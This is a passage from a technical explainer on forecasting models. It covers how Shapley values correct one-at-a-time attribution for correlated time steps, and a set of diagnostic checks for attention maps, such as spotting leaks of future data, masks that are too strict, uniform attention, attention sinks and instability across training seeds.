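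Neighbouring time steps create the same problem, because the temperature at 14:00 is usually close to that at 15:00. Suppose a model raises its forecast by 8 megawatts based on the average of the two readings, and the forecast is exactly right. If an analyst replaces both readings with values that remove the adjustment, the squared error is 8², or 64. Replacing only one removes half the adjustment, so the squared error is 4², or 16.

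Testing the hours separately attributes 16 of the squared error to each, or 32 in total, although together they account for 64. Shapley values correct the total by averaging each hour's contribution over both orders in which the readings can be restored. Whichever reading is restored first reduces the squared error by 48, and the other reduces it by 16, so each hour gets the average, 32.

*TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern with two noisy copies of the same signal. When the copies had a correlation of 0.98, removing them one at a time accounted for 50% of their joint value, while Shapley values accounted for 104%, which is consistent with 100% given a sampling error of 8 percentage points. When the correlation was 0.20, the difference between the methods was too small to distinguish from chance.

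Attention doesn't have an equivalent correction, so a heatmap can still make one of two interchangeable hours look far more important than the other.

An analyst can reduce this problem by testing groups of related inputs together, such as a whole afternoon or all the weather variables. The results still depend on which values replace the removed inputs. Zhao and colleagues found that Shapley rankings were better than one-at-a-time rankings at identifying inputs whose removal harms the forecast, but only when they replaced the removed values with averages. The advantage disappeared when they estimated those values from the remaining inputs.

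### Diagnostic uses and the checks that follow

An attention map can help reveal whether a forecasting model has access to future data. In a model that blocks attention to later positions, any weight above zero in the blocked area indicates an error. Attention to a future hour is harmless if the token for that hour contains only information available in advance, such as a holiday flag. To check for a leak, an analyst can change the future demand values and rerun the model, and the forecast should stay exactly the same. This test can also catch leaks outside attention, such as rescaling a window with an average that includes future demand.

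A map can also reveal a mask that is too strict. On the German load data, the Temporal Fusion Transformer made large errors before Christmas. Hertel and colleagues attribute these errors partly to its mask, which prevented the first days of the forecast from using later days' holiday flags.

**Uniform attention.** If the weights become almost equal, the model may have stopped distinguishing between tokens, or the tokens may have become nearly identical. The flat profile in the Panama experiment suggests that a sudden flattening could mean a weather feed has failed and is sending constant values, so the raw inputs are the first thing to check. If they look normal, replacing the weights with exactly equal ones will show whether the remaining differences affect the forecast. Uniform attention isn't always a fault, since the volatility model spread its attention evenly in calm markets.

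A column that stays bright for every forecast hour may be an attention sink, especially if its weighted value vector is short. An analyst can test this by changing the data at that position. If the forecast barely changes, the bright column probably doesn't mark an important hour.

A weight that stays near zero can suggest that the model isn't using an input, perhaps because of a data error. But some inputs matter only occasionally. In the grocery model, future regional holidays had a median weight of 0.014 and a 90th percentile of 0.060. An average over all days would hide any effect on the few days with a regional holiday. To test for an effect, the analyst can change the holiday flag on those days and measure the change in predicted sales. The analyst can also train the model without the flag to find out whether it is needed.

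Attention maps can reveal instability between training runs. If they differ greatly between seeds, no single map should be interpreted on its own. In the Panama study, the lift around the observed peak ranged from 1.12 to 1.56 over three seeds. When maps differ, the next step is to compare the models' forecasts and how those forecasts respond to the same change in input. If both agree, the models may be reaching the same result through different internal computations. Otherwise, they may depend on different information, which could matter when conditions change.

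A forecast whose attention pattern is far from the average may come from an unusual period and deserve a closer look. For hourly data, the comparison should use forecasts that start at the same time of day, or an ordinary daily cycle could look like a regime change. The analyst can then check whether forecasts farther from the average have larger errors, and whether this distance predicts those errors better than a simple measure such as recent volatility or a holiday flag.
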